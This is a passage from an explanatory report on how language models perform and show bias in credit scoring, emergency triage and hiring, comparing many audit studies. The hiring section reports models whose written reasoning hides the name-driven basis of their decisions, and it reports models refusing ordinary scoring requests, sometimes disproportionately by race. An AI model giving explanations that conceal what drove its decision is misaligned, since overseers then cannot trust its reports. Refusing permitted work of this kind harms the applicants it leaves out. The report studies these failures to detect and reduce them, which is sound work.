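p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

The measure is zero when the stated and true probabilities are equal. Stating 10% when the true probability is 18% gives about 0.03. Unlike the ECE, the measure is calculated separately for each case, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out.

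Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true credit risks among 16 current models, each given 25 example companies with their outcomes. Dai and colleagues also varied the number of examples for two models, Jev and GPT-5.6 Luna, and both estimated credit risk better with more examples. But on a different task, predicting whether a scientific paper would be accepted, Luna's error doubled when the number of examples rose from zero to 50.

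The comparison of probabilities did not include a conventional model, so it doesn't show whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 would beat one. The simulated companies also follow fixed rules, whereas people default for reasons that may never appear in a loan file, such as illness or divorce.

A lender with records of past outcomes can correct poor calibration. *CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-scoring system, adjusts XGBoost's raw probability using an S-shaped curve fitted to real outcomes. It then predicts default for anyone whose adjusted probability is 23% or higher. That cut-off would suit a lender that, by the break-even formula, loses about 3.3 times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports that corrections of this kind cut XGBoost's calibration error by 76% on a set of German loans, but a random forest's by less than 2%.

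Conventional models also need calibration checks. The system in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* had a calibration error of 0.117, more than twice its developers' limit of 0.05, and was consistently overconfident in the low-risk range where most applicants fall. Recalibration could also correct a language model's scores, but it can't improve a poor ranking, and a lender would need to repeat it after any change to the model or the prompt.

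### Race, names and places in loan audits

In 2023, American lenders rejected 16.6% of Black applicants for standard home-purchase loans, compared with 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. According to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, differences in measurable risk explain most of the racial gap in denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. Audits of language models keep the applicant's risk the same and change only the signs of race.

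Bowen and colleagues created 6,000 versions of 1,000 real mortgage applications by giving each one three different credit scores and two different races. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them. The gaps were larger for riskier loans. For applicants with a credit score one standard deviation below average, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points.

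All eight models in the study, which date from 2023 and 2024, suggested higher rates for Black applicants. Claude 3 Opus also answered 74% of the requests about Black applicants but nearly all of those about white applicants. A system that treats a refusal as a rejection would therefore discriminate against Black applicants.

When the prompt left out race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates that were on average 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers, mostly because of differences in credit scores and other measures of risk. When the prompt included race, the difference rose to 68 basis points. The extra interest did not seem to reflect extra risk, since Black and white borrowers in the sample of 1,000 real mortgages fell behind on payments at similar rates, although a sample of that size could miss a modest difference.

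Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five open models on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. When given a full financial profile and the applicant's race, the models charged Black applicants 5 to 32 basis points more on average. Cook and Kazinnik compare this with a 2022 study by Popick, which found a gap of 6.5 basis points in real mortgages after adjusting for similar facts.

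A lender would be unlikely to include race in a prompt, so both studies also tested proxies for it. When Bowen and colleagues used names instead of stated race, the approval gap fell from 8.5 points to 1.3, and the interest gap fell from 35 basis points to 10. When they instead used the city with the largest or smallest Black share of the population in each state, the interest gap was 6 basis points. Cook and Kazinnik used the applicant's college, either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, and found gaps of 1 to 16 basis points. But almost all students at Brigham Young belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so that comparison mixes race with religion.

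### One application, two neighbourhoods

A neighbourhood can also act as a proxy for race or ethnicity. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations in five American states. They showed each application to four models, once with its real neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area, keeping the applicant's income, debts and loan the same. They did this with four versions of the instructions, which made 267,936 evaluations in total.

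The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications with the real neighbourhood and 34.0% with the white one. The table shows each model's gap under the basic instructions, averaged over the 15 combinations of state and group.

| Model | Average gap in denials (percentage points) | Combinations with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 15 of 15 |
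| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 2 of 15 |

The study's design probably makes these gaps larger than a lender would see. All four models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a lender would be more likely to use a larger one. Real lenders had also rejected all of the applications, so the study includes no strong ones. Bowen and colleagues found larger gaps for riskier loans, so the average gap across all applicants would probably be smaller.

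The prompt also stated the minority share of the neighbourhood's population as a percentage, a line that a lender could delete. The study therefore tests whether a model ignores racial information it is given, not whether it infers race from an address. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's income as well, which could differ by up to 10% between the two versions, so part of the gap may be a response to income.

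The files also contained no credit score, savings or employment history, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. Cook and Kazinnik's results for Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the widest gap here, support that explanation. Its interest rates for Black applicants were 59 basis points higher when it was given only a credit score and the applicant's race, but 5 basis points higher when it was given a full financial profile. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, however, the full profile widened the gap from 13 to 32 basis points.

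Finally, the prompts did not use each model's own chat markers, which Chen and Xiao found can change scores considerably.

An audit that varied only applicants' names found no gap in the same Llama model. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Their main model, Gemma-3-12B, approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. The implied 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B also treated the two groups alike.

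That audit may understate the effect of names because it combined incomes and loan amounts at random. Random combinations produce easy rejections, such as a request for $1 million from someone earning $40,000, and leave fewer close cases. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, which also used names, found no significant racial gap in lending either.

The audits suggest that models respond strongly to stated race or a stated minority percentage, and weakly or not at all to names. Removing explicit racial information should therefore prevent most of the disparity, but perhaps not all. The models that Bowen and colleagues tested are old, and no audit here shows how the strongest current models treat neighbourhoods.

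### Reasons for denial

American lenders have to give rejected applicants specific reasons, which borrowers can use to decide what to do next. Suppose Elena Marsh applies for a mortgage and the lender rejects her because her debts are too large for her income. If the lender tells her this, she can pay off a loan or look for a cheaper home before she applies again. If the lender wrongly blames her credit history, she may spend a year improving her credit and then be rejected again for the same debts. If the lender gives the reason only as "other", she won't know what to fix or dispute.

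Agarwal and colleagues had the models choose reasons for denial from the nine standard ones that lenders report to the government. They then looked at applications that a model had denied with both the real neighbourhood and a white one. The version with the real neighbourhood usually received more reasons, even from Mistral-7B, which had almost no gap in its decisions. An audit of approval rates alone would have missed this difference. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Mistral gave an average of 3.47 reasons with the real neighbourhood and 2.56 with the white one. It cited "other" in 51.3% of these denials with the real neighbourhood, compared with 7.7% with the white one.

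Some of the models' reasons for denying loans had no basis in the file. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral (the property's value as security for the loan) in 39.7% of denials for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 25.4% for matched white neighbourhoods, although the loan was the same percentage of the property's value in both versions. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, which has extra training on financial text, cited credit history more often in Black neighbourhoods in Georgia (52.6% compared with 45.9%), even though the prompt contained no information about credit history.

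The models' reasons also matched the real lenders' poorly. Agarwal and colleagues measured the match by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of reasons on both lists divided by the number on either. If a lender's reasons are debt and collateral and a model's are collateral, credit history and "other", the similarity is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. The scores are low partly because the files were thin. If the prompt doesn't mention savings, a model has no basis for listing a lack of savings as a reason.

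Instructions to avoid bias sometimes made a model's reasons less useful. When instructed to obey fair-lending law, Qwen2.5-7B gave applicants in minority neighbourhoods fewer specific reasons and cited "other" more often.

A language model may give a specific and plausible reason that did not drive its decision. AlMarri and colleagues asked their models whether each fact in a loan file counted for or against the borrower. The answers often didn't match the facts' SHAP values, which estimate how much each fact moves a score by replacing facts with typical values and rerunning the model. A lender can read the reasons for a logistic regression's decision from the formula's weights, but it has to test the reasons a language model gives, for example by reducing the applicant's debts in the file and checking whether the answer changes.

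## Sorting patients by urgency

An emergency department can't see everyone at once, so a nurse or doctor assesses each new arrival and decides who goes first. Hospitals call this triage. The main American system, which some hospitals in other countries also use, is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). It has five levels, and staff choose one by answering a few questions in order:

- Does the patient need a life-saving intervention immediately, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
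- Is the patient at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
- If neither applies, how many kinds of resource, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids, will the patient probably need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Dangerous vital signs, such as a very fast pulse, can move a level 3 patient up to level 2.

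Undertriage, rating a patient as less urgent than they are, can delay life-saving treatment. Overtriage, rating a patient as more urgent than they are, mostly wastes staff time and beds, although in a crowded department it also makes other patients wait longer. The break-even formula for loans applies here too. If missing an emergency does 49 times as much harm as rushing someone who could have waited, staff should prioritise anyone whose chance of having an emergency is above 1 ÷ (1 + 49), or 2%, even though this means overtriaging many people.

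### How high accuracy can hide undertriage

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) uses Boston hospital records in which 5.9% of patients were at level 1, 33.5% at level 2, 53.6% at level 3 and 7.0% at levels 4 and 5. Suppose a model rates 1,000 patients with roughly that mix.

| True level | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (60 patients) | 12 | 47 | 1 | 0 |
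| 2 (335 patients) | 3 | 300 | 32 | 0 |
| 3 (535 patients) | 0 | 30 | 490 | 15 |
| 4 or 5 (70 patients) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 |

The model assigns the correct urgency level to 86.2% of patients and is off by more than one level for only one patient. But it underestimates the urgency of 48 of the 60 patients who need immediate help (80%).

The usual measure of agreement in triage research, quadratic weighted kappa, doesn't reveal the problem either. It squares the size of each error, so a two-level error counts four times as much as a one-level error:

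κ = 1 − (total squared error ÷ total squared error expected by chance)

The expected figure is what the model would get if its ratings were shuffled at random among the patients. Here the result is 1 − (141 ÷ 901), or 0.84. Researchers often call anything above 0.80 almost perfect agreement.

In Young and Matthews' test, Gemini-3-Flash was within one level of the hospital's rating 92.7% of the time, but it rated 78% of level 1 patients, the most urgent group, as level 2. All five models they tested rarely used level 1. Level 2 patients still get care quickly, and staff would usually notice someone struggling to breathe, so the harm would depend on whether anyone looked at the patient as well as the rating.

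### Accuracy on real records

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Emergency physicians had given each patient an ESI level on arrival. The models received the patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness if staff had recorded them.

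| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Average shift towards more urgent (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 |

Exact agreement alone is a poor measure of how well a model sorts patients. GPT-5 Instant matched the physicians' ratings nearly as often as Gemini 2.5 did, but its kappa was far lower. In the Boston records, rating every patient level 3 would match the staff's ratings 53.6% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

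All seven models overtriaged on average, but they may still have dangerously undertriaged some patients, and the study gives no undertriage rate. Its test of hospital admission is more informative, with GPT-5 Instant predicting admission for fewer than 25% of the patients whom physicians admitted and Claude Sonnet 4 for about 75%. The models also gave unusable answers in 2.1% to 9.6% of cases, and a hospital would have to pass those cases to staff.

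The physicians' decisions served as the right answers, so the study can't show whether the models were better or worse than staff. The physicians could also see the patients. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models with physicians more directly, using written cases and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral. GPT-4o agreed with the majority view of three physicians 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians agreed with that view 90.5% of the time. Each physician's answer probably counted towards the majority, which would raise the physicians' figure. Most of the five models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

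### A different hospital and incomplete records

A model fitted to one hospital's records may do badly at another, where patients and triage habits differ. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested this with two sets of records. For the Boston set, they fitted conventional models to 10,000 patients from 2014–2016 and tested them on 1,000 patients from 2017–2019. For the Korean set, they used 689 patients from one hospital and tested on 580 from another, with Korea's five-level triage scale.

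They compared these models with GPT-4o, first using a simple prompt and then adding 40 similar past patients and their triage levels to the prompt. They also tested a small neural network that used BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, to turn each patient's main complaint into numbers.

| Method | Accuracy, Boston | Undertriage, Boston | Accuracy, Korea | Undertriage, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
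| Logistic regression | 58.6% | 23.7% | 45.4% | 42.5% |
| XGBoost | 59.3% | 22.8% | 35.1% | 57.0% |
| BioBERT network | 67.9% | 18.8% | 48.4% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 56.8% | 31.8% | 52.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o, 40 similar patients | 67.8% | 14.3% | 71.8% | 18.0% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language models are more robust than conventional ones. The Korean results support this, but the comparison favours GPT-4o because the logistic regression and XGBoost models were not given the patient's main complaint, and 689 patients is a small number to train them on. In Boston, where the BioBERT network was given the complaint and trained on plenty of data, it was as accurate as the best version of GPT-4o. The best Korean result should also be treated with caution, because the published rates of undertriage and overtriage add up to 39.2%, which is incompatible with 71.8% accuracy.

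The Boston sample included incomplete records by design, but the published accuracy figures combine them with complete ones. The study therefore measures the methods' accuracy on a realistic mixture without showing how much accuracy each one lost when information was missing.

Showing GPT-4o similar past patients improved its triage far more than step-by-step reasoning did. With a simple prompt, it undertriaged in Boston and overtriaged in Korea, probably because it lacked information about how strict each hospital was, which past cases provide.

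### What the mix of cases does to accuracy

Accuracy is often much higher on invented cases. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases and gave each one to six current models three times. The models were right in 89.11% of the 900 responses. The models had only three levels to choose from (emergency department, ordinary appointment or home), and the case descriptions were fairly complete.

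Half of the cases were emergencies, which the models found easiest. From the figures for each model, they recognised 98.7% of emergencies but chose correctly in only 79.6% of the other cases. If 10% of patients had emergencies instead of 50%, the same models would be right 81.5% of the time:

(0.10 × 98.7%) + (0.90 × 79.6%) = 81.5%

The overall undertriage rate can hide a higher rate among high-risk cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that three chatbots tested on respiratory questions undertriaged 4.7% to 13.3% of all cases but 8% to 22% of the high-risk ones.

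The urology models also varied in how often they gave a case the same level in all three runs, from 78% of cases for Claude Opus 4.8 to 96% for AQ, a Chinese health assistant. Claude failed to recommend emergency care in at least one run for three of the 25 emergencies. One of these patients was a 58-year-old with diabetes, a low fever, and numbness and swelling near the genitals, which can be signs of a fast-spreading infection that destroys tissue. Claude suggested an ordinary appointment "today or tomorrow".

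A response can assign the correct urgency level and still give unsafe advice. Kimi and DeepSeek correctly sent one patient to the emergency department, but also explained how to attempt a procedure at home that both reviewing urologists considered unsafe. Overall, 3.1% of responses contained a dangerous error.

### Changing the patient's sex, race or circumstances

Researchers test triage for bias much as they test hiring, by changing the patient's identity and keeping the symptoms the same. Young and Matthews made 9,346 pairs of files from the Boston records, changing only the patient's sex and first name. They also ran a version with name, age and sex removed. The two files in each pair were then identical, so any difference between their ratings was noise.

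| Model | Ratings that changed with sex and name | Ratings that changed between identical files | Woman rated less urgent, for each time the man was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 (could be chance) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 (could be chance) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

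Young and Matthews treat a change in more than 5% of pairs as a sign of sensitivity to sex, and all five models exceed that threshold. But three of the models changed their ratings about as often, or more often, when the files were identical. Removing the patient's age may have made those models less certain and therefore noisier, but Nemotron's rate of 43.8% is still weak evidence of bias.

The direction of the changes is better evidence, because noise should affect men and women equally. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent rating in about 8.2% of pairs and the man in 3.8%. For Gemini, the figures were 6.7% and 5.0%.

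Lee and colleagues found differences in the opposite direction in older models. They gave seven models 12 versions of each patient in a small public sample of Boston records. Three models gave women significantly more urgent ratings than men, by 0.11 to 0.27 levels, and the other four showed no significant difference. Racial differences were significant in five models. The widest gap was in GPT-4o-mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05. The results show white men with the lowest priority in only two models and tied for lowest in a third, although the researchers write that they had the lowest priority in every model. Asking the models to reason step by step removed or reduced most of the gaps.

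A patient's described identity can affect the kind of care a model recommends as well as its urgency. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social descriptions of the patient. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups, and they recommended more advanced scans for high-income patients. A recommendation for more care isn't always an advantage, because unnecessary procedures carry risks.

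A newer audit of pain treatment found much less evidence of bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models from families including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, some with several settings. It varied the patient in each case across four racial or ethnic groups and both sexes, and the prompt either stated the patient's identity or implied it with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

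On the 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in estimated pain was 0.17 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Six differences were significant under a looser correction within each model, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, one DeepSeek model offered Black men an opioid 10.3 percentage points more often than white men. The evidence on opioids is less precise, and the study couldn't rule out a gap of 10 percentage points in offers for nine of 238 comparisons. For comparison, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid in an earlier study of real emergency patients with similar pain scores, which Young and Matthews cite.

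The recommended opioid dose depended far more on the choice of model than on the patient's identity. For the same white male patients, the share of responses recommending the higher dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Pain treatment is a different decision from triage, though Vohra and Ravikiran's audit found no clear racial gap in triage either.

### Typing style and tone

The way patients write can also change a model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that kept the clinical facts, such as adding typos, extra spaces, anxious wording or slang. The four models tested then advised patients to manage at home 7% to 9% more often, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. Dramatic or informal language had the largest effect. The models also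 made about 7% more errors for women, and wrongly told more of them to stay at home.

This could hurt people who write in a second language or are anxious about their health. But the direction of the effect may depend on the model. *Sense and Sensitivity*, the follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that changes in tone and gender often made models recommend more unnecessary care. Emotional language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. A hospital therefore can't correct for tone by making every recommendation slightly more cautious.

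### When the answer should change

A patient's sex, age and sometimes ancestry can be medically relevant, whereas a job applicant's name has no bearing on whether they can do the job. Suppose Elena Marsh arrives at a hospital with sudden pain in her lower abdomen. She could have an ectopic pregnancy, which can cause fatal bleeding, while a man with the same pain could not. A model that gave both patients the same urgency rating would pass a bias test that checks whether ratings differ by sex, but it might put her at risk.

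In terms of probability, identity is relevant if it changes the risk after the model has taken into account everything else in the file:

P(emergency | symptoms, identity) ≠ P(emergency | symptoms)

A difference between groups does not by itself show that a ranking is unfair. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked seven chatbots which of two 10-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity when only their backgrounds differed. The chatbots chose the child from a low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions, and most of the chatbots usually chose Black or Hispanic children over white ones. Obesity is more common in these groups in the United States, so the answers may be accurate as averages. But if a file already contains a child's weight, diet and activity, the group average adds much less information, and relying on it could become stereotyping.

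Young and Matthews' pain study cites research in which half of the white medical students and trainee doctors sampled believed false claims about biological differences between Black and white people. Those who believed the claims rated a Black patient's pain lower.

Researchers have several ways to separate justified differences from unjustified ones. The simplest is to remove cases where identity clearly matters. For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews excluded pregnancy-related visits and left problems such as testicular and ovarian complaints out of the paired comparisons. In the first part of their pain study, they repeated the analysis without a case of sickle cell disease, which is more common in people with African ancestry, and reached the same conclusions. But this method does not remove cases such as chest pain, where sex and age can affect the risk in less obvious ways.

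Another method is to show both versions to physicians. Suppose a study changes the patient's sex in 1,000 files and gets these results:

| | Model's rating changes | Model's rating stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' rating changes | 20 | 30 |
| Physicians' rating stays the same | 60 | 890 |

The model changes 80 ratings, but the physicians' judgements support at most 20 of those changes, and it misses 30 others that the physicians thought necessary. A model that never changed its rating would look perfectly fair in an ordinary audit, but by the physicians' standard it would be wrong about 50 patients.

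*Sense and Sensitivity* uses part of this method, keeping only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after a change in gender or tone. Accuracy on those cases still fell by 1.3 percentage points for MedGemma-27B, 3.6 for GPT-4o and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but that comparison is unfair to the models because the researchers selected cases on which the physicians' answers were stable. Physicians can also share a bias, and their agreement would then make an unjustified difference look justified.

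Patient outcomes provide a more independent check, because they show whether the ratings are calibrated for both men and women. Young and Matthews found that, among patients DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the same rating, hospital admission rates for men and women differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Yet when only the patient's sex and name changed, this model's rating changes were the most lopsided against women, with the woman rated less urgent about twice as often as the man. The model may have used real differences in risk, or the hospital's admission decisions may have had a similar bias. Deaths or transfers to intensive care would be a better test, because they depend less on a doctor's discretion about whom to admit.

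Age is harder to leave out of triage than sex. When Young and Matthews removed name, sex and age together, all five models agreed less with the hospital. Kappa fell from 0.598 to 0.584 for Gemini-3-Flash and from 0.436 to 0.208 for Nemotron-3-Super. Removing age probably caused much of the drop.

### Chatbots that advise the public

Consumer chatbots advise people on how urgently they need care without a nurse or doctor involved. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health undertriaged the patient, recommending that they see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also overtriaged the patient in 83 of 128 responses about people who could safely stay at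 home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

The 52% figure comes from only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 undertriage errors. In a separate test of stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no undertriage errors in 128 responses. The combined undertriage rate for the two tests is 17%. The chatbot seems to recognise textbook emergencies but may miss those where the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

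Reassurance from a relative or friend also affected the advice, raising the share of changed responses in borderline cases from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most of the changed answers were still medically acceptable. Race and sex had no statistically significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out a meaningful one. The undertriage rate for Black patients could have been from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

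ChatGPT Health's crisis warnings were inconsistent too. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a message about a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms, but in none when the prompt also included normal laboratory results.

Older chatbots did worse than purpose-built symptom checkers on at least one test. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice for 15 of 37 real emergency patients and ChatGPT 4.0 for eight, compared with five for the symptom checker Ada.

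Tests on written cases also don't show how well people use a chatbot themselves. In a *Nature Medicine* study described by Live Science, chatbots were no better than an ordinary internet search at helping members of the public decide whether to seek care. People didn't always ask the right questions, and the answers often mixed good and bad advice. Hospital staff already use language models to sort patients' messages, according to MIT News, but none of these studies followed patients whose place in the queue depended on a model's rating.

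## Ways to remove the influence of race and sex from a score

An employer that finds applicants' names affecting its model's scores can tell the model to ignore race and sex, remove signs of identity from the file, edit the model's internal activity as it processes the file, or train the model further. Instructions and changes to the file are possible with any model. Editing internal activity requires a copy of the model's weights, and training requires either the weights or a provider that offers training as a service.

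### Telling the model to ignore identity

The first results were encouraging. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, gave Claude 2.0 paragraph-long descriptions of 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a mortgage or make a job offer. They varied the person's age, race and gender and compared each group with a 60-year-old white man:

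score = ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of a yes for the group and p₀ is the probability for the white man. Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60.

Tamkin and colleagues then added various instructions. One of the most effective told the model that the full profile was there only because of a technical quirk, that the law forbade using protected characteristics, and that it should imagine a version without them. The average score fell to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance of a yes into 54%. The new answers correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the instruction barely changed the rest of the model's judgement. They warned that the results might differ if people gave a model longer documents, such as résumés.

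*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes a test that changed the names and pronouns on real résumés from information technology workers. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. In a simple version of the test, four open models had average racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in the share of applicants they would interview.

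The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 1.9 points to 11.6, in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 7 to 9 points in the same direction. The gap mostly disappeared when the commercial models first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Clear gaps consistently favoured Black applicants and women, and they persisted after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

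No one instruction worked best in every case. The one adapted from Tamkin and colleagues tells the model not to discriminate against disadvantaged groups or favour them. With Meta's description, Mistral's racial gap was 4.1 points under this instruction, compared with 13 to 15 under the other three. But Gemini's gap was 10.8 points, about twice as large as under two of the others.

Some of the increase probably comes from a larger number of close decisions, since Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in the simple test but only 40% with Meta's description. The increase still matters to employers, because most vacancies attract far more applicants than an employer can interview.

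*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) also found that an instruction did little. The researchers converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models score them from 1 to 10 under male and female Japanese names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher. Telling the models to disregard the name and gender, tested in only one wording, reduced the gap by 0.02 points, which could be chance.

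Fairness instructions can do harm with very small models. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, measured how much a model's yes-or-no answers varied across four racial groups of names, on a scale from 0 (no variation) to 50. The instruction "Do not discriminate" raised Gemma 2B's score in a hiring task from 8.6 to 20.3. Several other fairness instructions lowered it to zero, but only because the model then rejected every applicant. An employer that tests an instruction should check how many people pass as well as the gap between groups. In the mortgage tests, an instruction to obey fair-lending law did subtler harm by making a model's reasons for denial vaguer.

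### Reasons that leave identity out

Reading a model's reasoning may not help an employer catch a biased decision. Karvonen and Marks tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision changed with the candidate's identity for 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

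One of those résumés described an engineer with about 20 years of military technology work. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it recommended rejection, citing the same military background and a lack of modern technology experience. In both explanations, the model also criticized the résumé's formatting. A recruiter who read only one of them would have had no reason to suspect that the name had affected the recommendation.

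Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences like this. A language model reads a few applications and suggests features that might affect decisions. For each feature, it then writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the feature and one that plays it down or removes it. The system reports a feature if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the model making the decisions cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs whose decision changed.

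On the résumés that Karvonen and Marks used, five of seven models favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names, usually without saying so. The gaps were about 3 to 5 points. The system also found, without being asked to look for it, that one model favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 different tests, and the system detected the bias in 34.

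Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned race-related features much more often than the other models' responses did. One such feature appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But a mention does not prove that the feature influenced the decision, because some of Grok's responses mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. Searching a model's reasoning for words about race can therefore miss biased decisions and flag unbiased ones.

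Asking a model for reasons doesn't reliably reduce bias either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, 18 models compared résumés in pairs, and asking them for a short explanation raised the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups from 6.5 to 7.2 points, although some models improved.

### Removing identity from the file

If software redacts a name before the model reads the file, the name can't affect the score. Hoffstedde and colleagues confirmed this for four of their models, where redaction removed 0.135 of a 0.139-point gap between women and men. The fifth, GPT-4o, refused to score 42% of the redacted files. The software had replaced each name with a placeholder for a private person, which apparently triggered the model's safety behaviour.

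Removing the name from a résumé can leave other clues to race and sex. Elena Marsh's résumé might still list a women's engineering society or a women's college. Karvonen and Marks tested the effect of colleges by removing names and adding one line about membership in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). Four open models favoured graduates of the historically Black colleges by 2.3 to 7.6 points on average, despite instructions not to discriminate. A college also signals prestige and region, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, so race probably accounts for much of it.

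*Small Changes, Big Impact* tested languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. Its researchers wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, with details typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women. Models could identify both ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. The test used F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. For Gemini 3 Flash, the results depended on which details remained:

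| Details left in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
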